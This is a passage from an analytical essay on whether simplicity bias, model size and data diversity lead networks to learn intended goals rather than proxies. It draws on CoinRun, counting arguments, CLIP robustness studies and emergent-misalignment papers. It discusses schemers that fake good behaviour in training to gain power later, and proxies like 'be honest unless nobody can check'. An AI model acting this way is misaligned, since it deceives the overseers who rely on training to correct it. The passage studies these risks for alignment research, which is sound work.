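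Huh and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the claim that networks favour simple fits even without an explicit penalty, including one by Goldblum and colleagues (2023). Teney and colleagues describe that paper as a case for a few widely applicable architectures whose simplicity bias suits real-world data. This suggests that the bias is useful, but does not by itself imply that it grows with network size.

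Wilson argues that a large model can generalize well if it combines flexibility with a preference for simple solutions, and that adding parameters is one way to create this preference. In one comparison, he fitted curves using powers of x up to 15, with a larger penalty on higher powers. These curves performed as well as or better than both simpler curves and unpenalized curves at every dataset size. But in this example, the number of parameters and the strength of the preference were chosen separately.

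Suppose the only training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which y = x, y = x² and every higher power fit equally well. Let the penalty on the coefficient w_j of xʲ be γʲw_j², where a larger γ means a stronger preference for low powers. The solution with the lowest penalty is a mixture of powers. The straight line predicts 2 at x = 2, so comparing the mixture's prediction there with 2 shows how far it departs from the line.

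| γ | Highest power available | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 15.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.25 |

With a weak penalty, the larger model is much further from the straight line than the smaller one, but with a strong penalty, size hardly matters. Extra parameters never bring the curve closer to the line here, because each one adds another complex option without changing the preference between the existing ones. A neural network has no explicit penalty on each function, so training might behave differently, but a larger model doesn't automatically have a stronger simplicity bias.

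Evidence from neural networks gives little support for a steady increase in simplicity bias with size. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function in question, adding parameters should barely change each function's probability. They infer this from their formulas, not from comparing many sizes. Teney and colleagues cite their own earlier work for the view that a network's width affects its capacity but not its inductive biases. Mingard and colleagues report in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) that they could not significantly increase the bias towards simplicity. They add that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find, and that simplicity is probably only one of many biases in these networks.

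Results on natural images are less uniform. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where fine texture matters, such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Networks with between 2.5 and 25.6 million parameters all relied heavily on low-frequency cues such as shading. Removing those cues from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the networks had been making too little use of more useful information. Some pretrained models, which ranged up to 840 million parameters, had the same weakness. Using a large model could reduce it, whereas a bias towards low frequencies that grew with size would make it worse, but the large models had also been pretrained on far more varied images.

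## Whether the intended goal is the simpler one

A strong simplicity bias helps developers only if the intended goal is the simpler one for the network. In CoinRun it probably isn't, because an agent can head right without being able to recognise a coin. A large language model, however, has already learned a great deal about the world and about people by the time developers train it towards a goal, and this might make the intended goal simpler for it than an accidental proxy.

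### Compression and accidental patterns

One argument for the intended goal being simpler is that accidental proxies tend to be shallow patterns. For example, drownings rise with ice-cream sales because both rise in hot weather, so a model that predicts drownings from sales alone does worse than one that uses the temperature. A model that predicts its data well can also compress them well, and larger models do both better. Fewer descriptions of the data meet a higher standard of compression, but the true causal structure is always among them. Scale should therefore gradually remove rules based on accidental correlations.

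The argument works for a proxy that predicts less well than the real cause. Suppose half of all days are hot. Ice-cream sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cold ones. Someone drowns on 20% of hot days and 2% of cold ones, regardless of sales. A model that uses only sales needs an average of 0.459 bits a day to record whether anyone drowned, and one that uses temperature needs 0.432. If the temperature rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the rule and its records together take fewer bits than the sales rule and its records after about 37,000 days.

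With a perfectly correlated proxy such as "head right", there is no such saving, so a better compressor keeps whichever rule is shorter. This is easy to miss because "shallow" can mean either that a pattern predicts poorly, in which case compression removes it, or that it is short, in which case compression favours it.

Better compression can even make a network rely on an accidental cue. For example, Marty and colleagues' networks switched from using the digit's shape to using memorized patterns that also predicted the flipped labels.

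A model that learns that hot weather leads to more drownings can still use the correlation between drownings and ice-cream sales. Sales help to predict drownings on days with no temperature reading, so a model trained to predict well will use both the cause and the correlation. It might still answer correctly that banning ice cream would save nobody. Predictive accuracy doesn't determine whether the cause or the correlation will guide the model's behaviour once developers train it to act.

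### Pointing to a concept the model already has

Better compression may still give a model a good set of concepts, including concepts of what people want. A network that starts from random weights has to build every concept its goal refers to. A pretrained model may already have a concept of honesty, because it helps to predict what people write. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect the model's behaviour to that concept, which could be simple even if honesty is very hard to define from scratch.

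Suppose a model has a million concepts, all equally accessible. Picking out one of them takes

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 20\text{ bits}.$$

The intended goal then takes 20 bits to specify, however complicated the concept is inside. A proxy that is also a single concept takes 20 bits too, so neither is simpler. With the stock of concepts, specifying the intended goal takes far fewer bits than it would from scratch, but the same is true of competing goals.

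The intended goal may also need several concepts. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If that takes three concepts, specifying the goal takes 60 bits, compared with 20 for a proxy such as "be informative". If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the proxy is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as the intended goal.

In a real model, some concepts are probably more accessible than others. An efficient code gives shorter names to concepts that come up more often, so a concept with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. One that comes up one time in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The table compares several cases.

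| Intended goal | Proxy | Odds, intended goal to proxy |
|---|---|---|
| one ordinary concept, 20 bits | one ordinary concept, 20 bits | 1 to 1 |
| three ordinary concepts, 60 bits | one ordinary concept, 20 bits | 1 to a trillion |
| one common concept, 10 bits | one ordinary concept, 20 bits | 1,000 to 1 |
| three common concepts, 30 bits | one ordinary concept, 20 bits | 1 to 1,000 |
| one ordinary concept, 20 bits | the same concept and an exception, 40 bits | a million to 1 |

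The last row covers proxies such as "be honest unless nobody can check". The proxy contains the whole intended goal and adds a condition, so it has to be longer. Simplicity bias is most useful against proxies like this.

A larger model might widen the gap between the two goals or close it. If the model has a billion equally accessible concepts, each takes 30 bits to specify. A goal that needs three concepts then takes 90 bits and a goal that needs one takes 30, so the gap grows from 40 bits to 60. But the larger model may have a single concept for something the smaller one needed three to express, and then both goals take 30 bits. These figures are invented, and there is no agreed way to count a model's concepts or measure how accessible each one is.

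For the argument to hold, the model must also act on the concept it has learned. A model can represent what people want without acting on it, and fine-tuning may instead tie its behaviour to a collection of special cases.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two ways a shorter goal could gain an advantage. It might take up fewer parameters, leaving more for earning reward. Or training might favour simple goals even when they earn no extra reward, which would make simplicity part of its inductive bias.

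The first effect should shrink as networks grow. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits of storage, so a saving of 40 bits is about 2.5 billionths of the total. Carlsmith is tempted to think such savings are too small to matter, though he notes that they may matter more early in training, when the network has fewer useful structures to work with. In a large trained model, the length of a goal probably matters mainly through inductive bias, if it matters at all.

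### Counting the goals that fit

Even if the intended goal is as simple as each proxy, it doesn't have an even chance of being learned when there are many proxies. If one concept in 10,000 fits the training data, a model with a million concepts has 100 goals that fit, and only one of them is the intended goal.

Carlsmith examines a similar counting argument about schemers, systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, which assumes that training is equally likely to select any model that scores well. He gives weight to a looser version, in which scheming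 is worth taking seriously because there are many ways to end up with a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most other sums wrong, but trained networks do generalize. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that reach near-perfect accuracy in training but do no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training avoids such networks, though they are often close to the ones it finds.

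In the discussion below the essay, several commenters reply that the count should give more weight to simpler functions. One describes counting and simplicity as two sides of the same argument, and credits part of the reasoning to Evan Hubinger, who has made the counting argument for schemers himself. Suppose a network's parameters take up N bits and a function fixes only k of them. The other N − k bits can take any value, so the function's share of all settings is

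$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N}=2^{-k}.$$

Counting parameter settings therefore favours short functions automatically. Memorizing 992 sums, each with 19,999 possible answers, takes about 14,000 bits, while a rule for addition takes a few characters in most programming languages. A weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a simplicity argument would wrongly predict overfitting, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every new problem, which is simpler than adding. But that network would still have to store the 992 training answers, which makes its full description much longer. Proxies don't usually have this disadvantage. "Head right" requires no memorizing, so the bias that stops a network from memorizing sums doesn't stop it from learning this goal.

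Their more serious objection is that nobody has said which kind of simplicity matters. If a simple goal is one with a short name in an efficient code, and an efficient code gives short names to likely things, then calling a goal simple only means that it is likely. We then can't use intuitions about which goals sound simple to predict what training will produce. This objection applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic uses of the pointing argument.

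They also mention neural networks' bias towards slowly varying functions, which counts against schemers because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with it. Carlsmith makes a related argument about speed, since a schemer must use extra computation to work out when to misbehave. He thinks this disadvantage outweighs whatever a schemer gains from having a simpler goal, but he isn't sure that either is large. Neither argument gives much reason to rule out an ordinary proxy, because an agent that heads right in every level doesn't need to switch behaviour or do any extra reasoning.

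The weighted count also shows how much simpler the intended goal would have to be. Suppose M proxies fit the training data and each is d bits longer than the intended goal. The odds in favour of the intended goal, against all of them together, are

$$\frac{2^{d}}{M}.$$

With 99 proxies and no difference in length, the intended goal has a 1% chance. If it is 10 bits shorter than each proxy, its chance rises to 91%. But if a larger model has a billion concepts and one in 10,000 still fits the training data, there are 99,999 proxies, and a 10-bit advantage gives the intended goal only a 1% chance. It would need an advantage of about 17 bits for even odds. Some of these proxies would differ from the intended goal only in situations that rarely arise, so the number of harmful ones could be much smaller.

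Any such calculation depends on how one lists the goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord perpendicular to the radius there, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. A random goal, like a random chord, has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is chosen.

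A commenter replies that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any list, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author answers that only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs on such animals without much difficulty. Counting possible outcomes is a poor guide to what a selection process will produce when it strongly favours some of them. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny. When a proxy is perfectly correlated with the intended goal, feedback doesn't select between the two, so the author's reply has to rely on inductive bias.

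### Why skills and goals may generalize differently

Simplicity bias evidently helps networks learn skills that carry over to new situations, but there is an argument against expecting the same for goals. A short rule about addition or falling objects that works in training will usually work elsewhere, because arithmetic and gravity are the same everywhere. There is no similar reason for the shortest goal that fits the training data to be the one the designers intended.

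Experience also corrects mistakes in skill. A delivery robot with a street in the wrong place on its map will run into a dead end and can then correct the map, whatever it is trying to deliver. But if its map is perfect and it has learned to take every parcel to the nearest house, it will get there without difficulty, and nothing about the journey will show that the goal was wrong. Even if it found out what its designers wanted, it would use the goal it already had to decide whether to change.

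Similarly, human sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who use contraception don't usually regard their desire as an error that needs correcting.

Almost any demanding environment teaches some general competence, even if its designers made mistakes. Only feedback that depends on what people want can teach a system to pursue what people want, and errors in that feedback may teach it something else. If this is right, larger models could become much more reliable at carrying out tasks without their goals improving to match. The CoinRun agents fit this pattern, since in new levels they avoided enemies but ran past the coin.

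The contrast is weaker during training, when feedback can correct a wrong goal in any case where it and the intended goal call for different actions. The contrast also depends on the goal. A robot whose goal is to take each parcel wherever the sender wishes has a reason to learn from a complaint, just as it learns from a dead end. With a goal like this, some mistakes about what people want become mistakes about facts, which a capable system is good at correcting. But training would first have to produce that goal, and "avoid complaints" would fit much of the same feedback. Similarly, feedback on a model's answers to questions can fit both the goal of reporting the truth and the goal of predicting what its grader will accept.

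### Language models given an ambiguous task

These arguments are about which of several solutions a model will learn, and researchers can test such claims on simpler choices. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave language models prompts containing examples that fitted two rules equally well. The models had to infer a rule from these examples without any change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning.

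In one task, each prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The label could therefore depend on either sentiment or subject. Si and colleagues tested the models on 1,200 cases where the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

One study compared two versions of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI: a base model and one trained further to follow instructions. Both had a strong bias towards classifying reviews by sentiment rather than by alternatives such as length or the final punctuation mark. Here their bias favoured the rule that most people would have intended.

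The base and instruction-tuned models differed on tasks involving pairs of texts. In MultiNLI, the intended rule was whether one sentence followed from another. When the examples also fitted a rule based on whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, the base model classified the text by its source in 87.9% of test cases, and the instruction-tuned model in 28.7%. Across all the tasks except sentiment, the base model used the intended rule 39.5% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model 59.1%.

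Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. This would fit the version of the pointing argument in which familiar concepts are easier to point to. But the two versions of the model also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. It also doesn't test the effect of size, since Si and colleagues left out smaller models, mainly because they often did no better than chance on such tasks.

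They also tried to steer the models towards the other rule. On MultiNLI, replacing half of the examples with ones that distinguished the two rules raised the share of test cases where the instruction-tuned model followed the source of the text from 28.7% to 66.0%. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to words that described the source raised it to 95.5%, even though the examples still fit both rules. Naming the concept worked better than giving evidence for it, as we would expect if the model was partly recognizing a task it had already learned.

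But evidence sometimes had almost no effect. In one test, the alternative rule was whether the second sentence contained a negation. Using examples that distinguished the two rules for half of the prompt raised the instruction-tuned model's use of that rule only from 34.7% to 35.4%. A strong bias helps if it agrees with the intended task but otherwise gets in the way. The model saw these examples only in its prompt, so the same number might have a larger effect if developers trained the model on them.

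### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Fine-tuning is a closer test because it changes the weights. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "behave badly".

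The calculation with concepts would favour the general rule. If "behave badly" is a single concept and "behave badly when writing code" needs two, the general rule takes 20 bits and the narrow one 40. This would also explain why the model doesn't learn to behave badly only when writing code. But if the model has a single concept for insecure code, both rules take 20 bits.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that learned the task but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong run that behaved better on general questions with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that training reaches broad misbehaviour more easily than narrow misbehaviour. However, a search over learning schedules could miss a narrow solution that another method would find, and it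 doesn't measure how much simpler one solution is than the other.

They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions alone, before fine-tuning, could predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. The misbehaviour varied across questions, and the earlier training seems to have influenced where it appeared. A single short rule such as "behave badly" would not by itself predict this variation.

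*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour on a new prompt depends strongly on how close that prompt is to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations. The paper rejects the idea that different fine-tuning runs converge on a common direction of misalignment inside the model. If the paper is right, bad behaviour spreads from the training cases to similar ones, and the model need not have learned a general goal because that goal was short. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, so reinforcement learning might produce a different pattern.

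Claims that the general solution is especially stable also need care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. With the lengths evened out and the meaning kept the same, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A test of whether training prefers a general solution could therefore be measuring an incidental feature of the data.

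Even a clear bias toward general solutions would not always favor the intended one. It would help developers who trained a model to be honest in one subject and hoped that it would be honest in others. But it would work against developers who wanted a model to write insecure code only for security exercises, because the rule they intended would be the narrow one.

### When simplicity would favour the intended goal

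Training is most likely to produce the intended goal when the network already represents it as a single, familiar concept and every proxy that fits the data needs something extra. In that case, a stronger simplicity bias in larger models would favor the intended goal. Scaling might also help without a stronger bias, if it made the intended goal simpler relative to its proxies. The feedback must also be accurate, because a model that learns to reproduce a grader's consistent mistakes will fit the data better than one that pursues the intended goal.

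Developers can make the intended goal more likely to be the simpler one by adding training cases where short proxies fail. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that CoinRun agents trained with the coin moved in a small share of levels could in principle have learned a more complicated rule, such as heading right except in those levels. If the coin were moved in 2,000 of 100,000 levels, listing the exceptions alone would take about 14,000 bits, while "go to the coin" covers every level without a list.

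A large network may have room to memorize exceptions anyway, as Sagawa and colleagues found with 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. Some simple proxies would still fit the training data even if every coin were moved. An agent that goes to any round yellow object would collect the coin in every level, and that goal could be just as simple for the network as the intended one.

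## Model size and data diversity as sources of robustness

Large image models usually classify unfamiliar kinds of photographs better than small ones. But they have usually also trained on more images, and more varied ones, so we can't tell from a simple comparison which of these differences helped. Researchers separate the effects by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. They also have to account for better classifiers tending to do better on every test, whether or not the data have shifted.

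### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on data that differ from ImageNet in various ways (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020). One test set, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the original test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but the classifiers did worse on the new one.

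Neither the accuracy on the new set nor the size of the drop is a fair measure of robustness. Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the original data and 75% on the shifted data, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on both tests, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on the original distribution predicts:

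$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

The baseline β comes from a line that Taori and colleagues fitted to 78 ordinary models, all trained on ImageNet alone. They fitted it to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=m\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+c.$$

Suppose the fit gives m = 1 and c = −ln 2, so that the shift halves the odds. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted data, or 66.7%. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the prediction is 81.8%. The first classifier therefore has an effective robustness of +8.3 points, and the second has −5.8. A model that stayed on the line as it improved from 80% to 90% would gain 15 points on the shifted data with zero effective robustness. A larger model can therefore be better in use even if it does no better on the shifted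 data than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

On ImageNetV2 the real fit was almost perfect. Taori and colleagues list results for each model, which makes it possible to compare networks of different sizes:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 69.8% | +0.5 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.8 |
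| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 78.3% | +0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 79.3% | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | with a billion Instagram images | 82.7% | +1.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, much wider | with a billion Instagram images | 85.4% | +1.3 |

Adding layers raised accuracy without consistently affecting effective robustness. Training the same ResNeXt on Instagram images increased effective robustness by about two points, and then widening the model added nothing more.

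Even the gains from data were unreliable, and on ImageNetV2 they were small. A 101-layer network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.2. In the best case that Taori and colleagues highlight, extra data narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Extra data helped much more on other shifts, by up to 29 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

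They also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to a thirty-second of the images. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy but the same effective robustness. They caution that this experiment didn't include datasets larger than ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, and that quantity alone might start to matter beyond that size.

### When models fall on a line, and when they don't

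*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. On many of these, a line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data fit the models almost exactly. Changing the size of a model, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on another dataset sometimes put models on a different line. This happened for the wildlife photographs, where the new test images came from cameras in new places, but not for the satellite images.

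Under other shifts, accuracy on familiar data had no linear relationship to accuracy on new data. In one set of tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why lines appear. They assume that the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifier has learned. With many input dimensions, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the shift itself does little harm, and what remains affects all classifiers alike. The line can disappear if someone who knows the models chooses the direction.

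Moving the coin is much closer to the second case, because it changes the feature on which agents with different goals disagree. Agents that all score near the maximum in training could score almost anything once the coin is moved, as the tissue classifiers did on shifted data. The line can even slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when wrong labels are combined with irrelevant features, models that do better on the original data can do worse on the shifted data.

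### What made CLIP robust

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web to match each image with its caption. It can classify a photograph by choosing the best fit from several descriptions. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP's accuracy also falls much less on several larger shifts. But CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways at once.

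Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find the cause of CLIP's robustness by elimination. To test whether language was responsible, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained the same kind of image network on these photographs twice, once with the captions and once with ordinary class labels. Both versions fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the trained text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

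The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, keeping CLIP-style images but removing nearly all the language. They first trained a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, using about 15 million Flickr images from the YFCC collection without their captions. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images that a plain text search could identify as having the name of exactly one ImageNet class in their captions.

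| Training on YFCC | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from a text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

CLIP's loss function, which rewards a network for giving matching items similar representations, did not explain the difference either. Three other methods with related objectives produced little or no effective robustness when the images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues also varied the text descriptions used at test time in over a hundred experiments. Some wordings appeared to increase effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

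Fang and colleagues conclude by elimination that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. The experiments on language and loss support this well, but the case against the other explanations is weaker. They rule out the amount of data by citing Taori, Miller and their colleagues, whose subsets were hundreds of times smaller than CLIP's training set, and they rule out model size by citing the original CLIP paper. They also show that training on YFCC gives more robustness than training on ImageNet, but they don't measure how diverse either dataset is, so the result is stronger evidence that the data source matters than that diversity is the reason.

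*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives a more specific reason for part of CLIP's success. It examines CLIP models trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, and estimates that 8% to 14% of a random sample of LAION consisted of renditions such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on the same number of images, all natural photographs, did much worse on renditions at every scale tested. CLIP had coped with drawings largely because it had already seen many of them. In the terms used for proxies, the renditions were distinguishing cases, and they made up a sizeable share of the data.

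### Mixing sources

Combining varied data sources may not give a model the strengths of each. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public collections of between 5 and 15 million images. No collection was best on every distribution shift. Images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from selected Reddit forums gave the highest effective robustness on familiar objects in odd positions.

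They then trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The result fell between the lines for the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one line to the other. Training on all 30 million images gave almost the same line as the 15-million-image mixture. Averaging the outputs of two models trained separately on the two sources also gave the same line.

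So adding a second source diluted the robustness that the better one provided. Suppose a tenth of the images in one collection are sketches, and another collection of the same size has none. Combining them keeps every sketch but halves the share to 5%. The result of training apparently depends more on the share of such images than on their number, much as the behavior of the maze agents in the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues depended heavily on the share of distinguishing levels.

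But part of the dilution may come from the measure. If the second collection improves accuracy on ordinary photographs, the line predicts a higher score on sketches. Effective robustness then falls even if the model recognises sketches as well as before. A developer who only wants a model that recognises more sketches might still be right to use both collections. But the results of Nguyen and colleagues do rule out treating "more diverse" as a single quantity that always goes up when one adds another source.

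### Shape, texture and size

The best-known evidence that size matters comes from tests on images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly classify these images by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify them by texture 70–80% of the time. Very large vision transformers, including Google's 22-billion-parameter ViT-22B, strongly favor shape. This looks like a case where a larger network relies on the cue that people intended instead of a misleading one.

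But ViT-22B also trained on a private collection of billions of images, so its preference for shape can't be attributed to its parameters alone. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) attributes this preference in large models such as CLIP to learning from images paired with text, which favours an image's broad meaning over its fine surface detail. Much smaller changes can have the same effect. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding guidance from language moved image classifiers from texture towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar preference in models trained on datasets of at most 1.5 million images, with a training schedule modelled on human development.

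The result on language guidance doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, because preferring shape is not the same as having effective robustness. The usual score is

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two numbers count answers that match the shape and answers that match the texture. It ignores every other answer. A network that goes by shape 80 times, by texture 20 times and gives an unrelated answer 900 times scores 0.8. One that recognises the shape 600 times and the texture 400 times scores only 0.6. *Visual Anagrams* therefore uses a version that corrects for accuracy on shape, and it still found that removing texture from the background could raise the score while the object's shape stayed the same. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes even the claim about standard networks.

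Direct comparisons of model size can also be confounded by other differences between the models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that larger CLIP models consistently beat smaller ones on altered images. On rotated images, one large model scored 57.4% and a small one 30.1%, but the large one also used higher-resolution images. The paper concludes that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness and that models trained on carefully selected data relied less on the background.

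*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison, using one family of networks with and without pretraining:

| Layers | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real-world data, from scratch | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| 50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
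| 101 | 57.0% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 67.5% |

Without pretraining, the larger networks did worse than the smallest. Pretraining improved all three, and on real-world data it improved the two larger ones most. Pham and colleagues had found something similar on Waterbirds, where size helped only the pretrained networks. A larger network may therefore benefit more from varied data, even if it gains little robustness from narrow data.

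Architecture can also affect robustness. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's usual vision transformer with a different design called Mamba. On one of its five shifted test sets, the new models beat a standard CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. Robustness therefore doesn't depend on data alone, but this result concerns the network's design rather than its number of parameters.

### Newer tests of quantity and variety

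The results from 2020 to 2022 concern image classifiers that are small by current standards, but later work mostly supports the view that the quantity and variety of data have different effects. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared CLIP models that it describes as identical in architecture and found minimal benefits from a much larger but less selective dataset.

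Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of data quantity and variety separately. Each image had two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape. With four colours and four shapes there are 16 combinations, and the network might see only eight of them in training, two for each colour and two for each shape. Training on more images of the same combinations did not improve the network's performance on the unseen ones, but adding more combinations, or more colours and shapes, did.

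They also explain how a few combinations can be enough. Suppose the network represents each image as the sum of a part for colour and a part for shape. Then

$$u_{\text{blue square}}=u_{\text{blue circle}}+u_{\text{red square}}-u_{\text{red circle}},$$

so it can work out a blue square without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues prove that with such a representation, two combinations for each colour and shape can suffice for perfect generalization. The catch is that networks developed this structure only when the training data were already diverse. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, had it only in part. And if each colour had appeared with just one shape, colour and shape would have been perfectly correlated, like the coin and the end of the level.

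*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found a close parallel in language models to the lines for images. It plotted loss on general text against loss on test tasks for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at various stages of training. Changing the pretraining data moved models to a clearly different curve, while changing their size had little or no effect on the curve. Replacing a transformer with Mamba also changed little, unlike in *CLIMP*. As with images, larger models still did better by moving further along their curve. The models trained for the paper had only about 400 million parameters, so it is less certain that the pattern holds for the largest models.

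Training for particular skills gives similar results. In *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025), 10,000 diverse reasoning examples often produced better results on new kinds of problem than 100,000 less diverse ones, while quantity mattered more on familiar kinds. *DIVE* (2026) trained language-model agents to use software tools. Expanding the training data from one domain to four, while keeping the total at 12,000 examples, helped more on unfamiliar tasks than increasing it from 12,000 examples to 48,000 with the same search and browsing tools. On most of the unfamiliar tests, agents trained on the largest narrow dataset did worse than agents trained on a smaller narrow one.

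Some kinds of variety in training data don't help. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) finds that varied environments and objects are crucial for training robots, but argues that other variety may matter less or even confuse the learner. There can also be a threshold of variety that training must reach before a model generalizes to new kinds of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each training task as a direction in space and widens the range of directions step by step. Models began to handle tasks outside the range once it extended about 120 degrees from its centre, and making the models deeper did not lower that threshold.

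### From recognising a coin to pursuing it

An image classifier's only task is recognition. Photographs of coins on tables, in hands and under water are all labelled "coin", so a varied collection gives the classifier correct feedback on cases that separate coins from their usual surroundings. An agent in CoinRun needs feedback on whether to go to the coin when it is not at the end of the level, which labelled photographs cannot provide, however many there are.

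Better recognition could still influence which goal the agent learns. In the linear example, suppose the agent perceives both x (progress to the right) and z (progress towards the coin) imperfectly, with independent errors of variance v_x and v_z that are small compared with the progress itself. The best prediction then gives them weights of about

$$a=\frac{v_z}{v_x+v_z},\qquad b=\frac{v_x}{v_x+v_z}.$$

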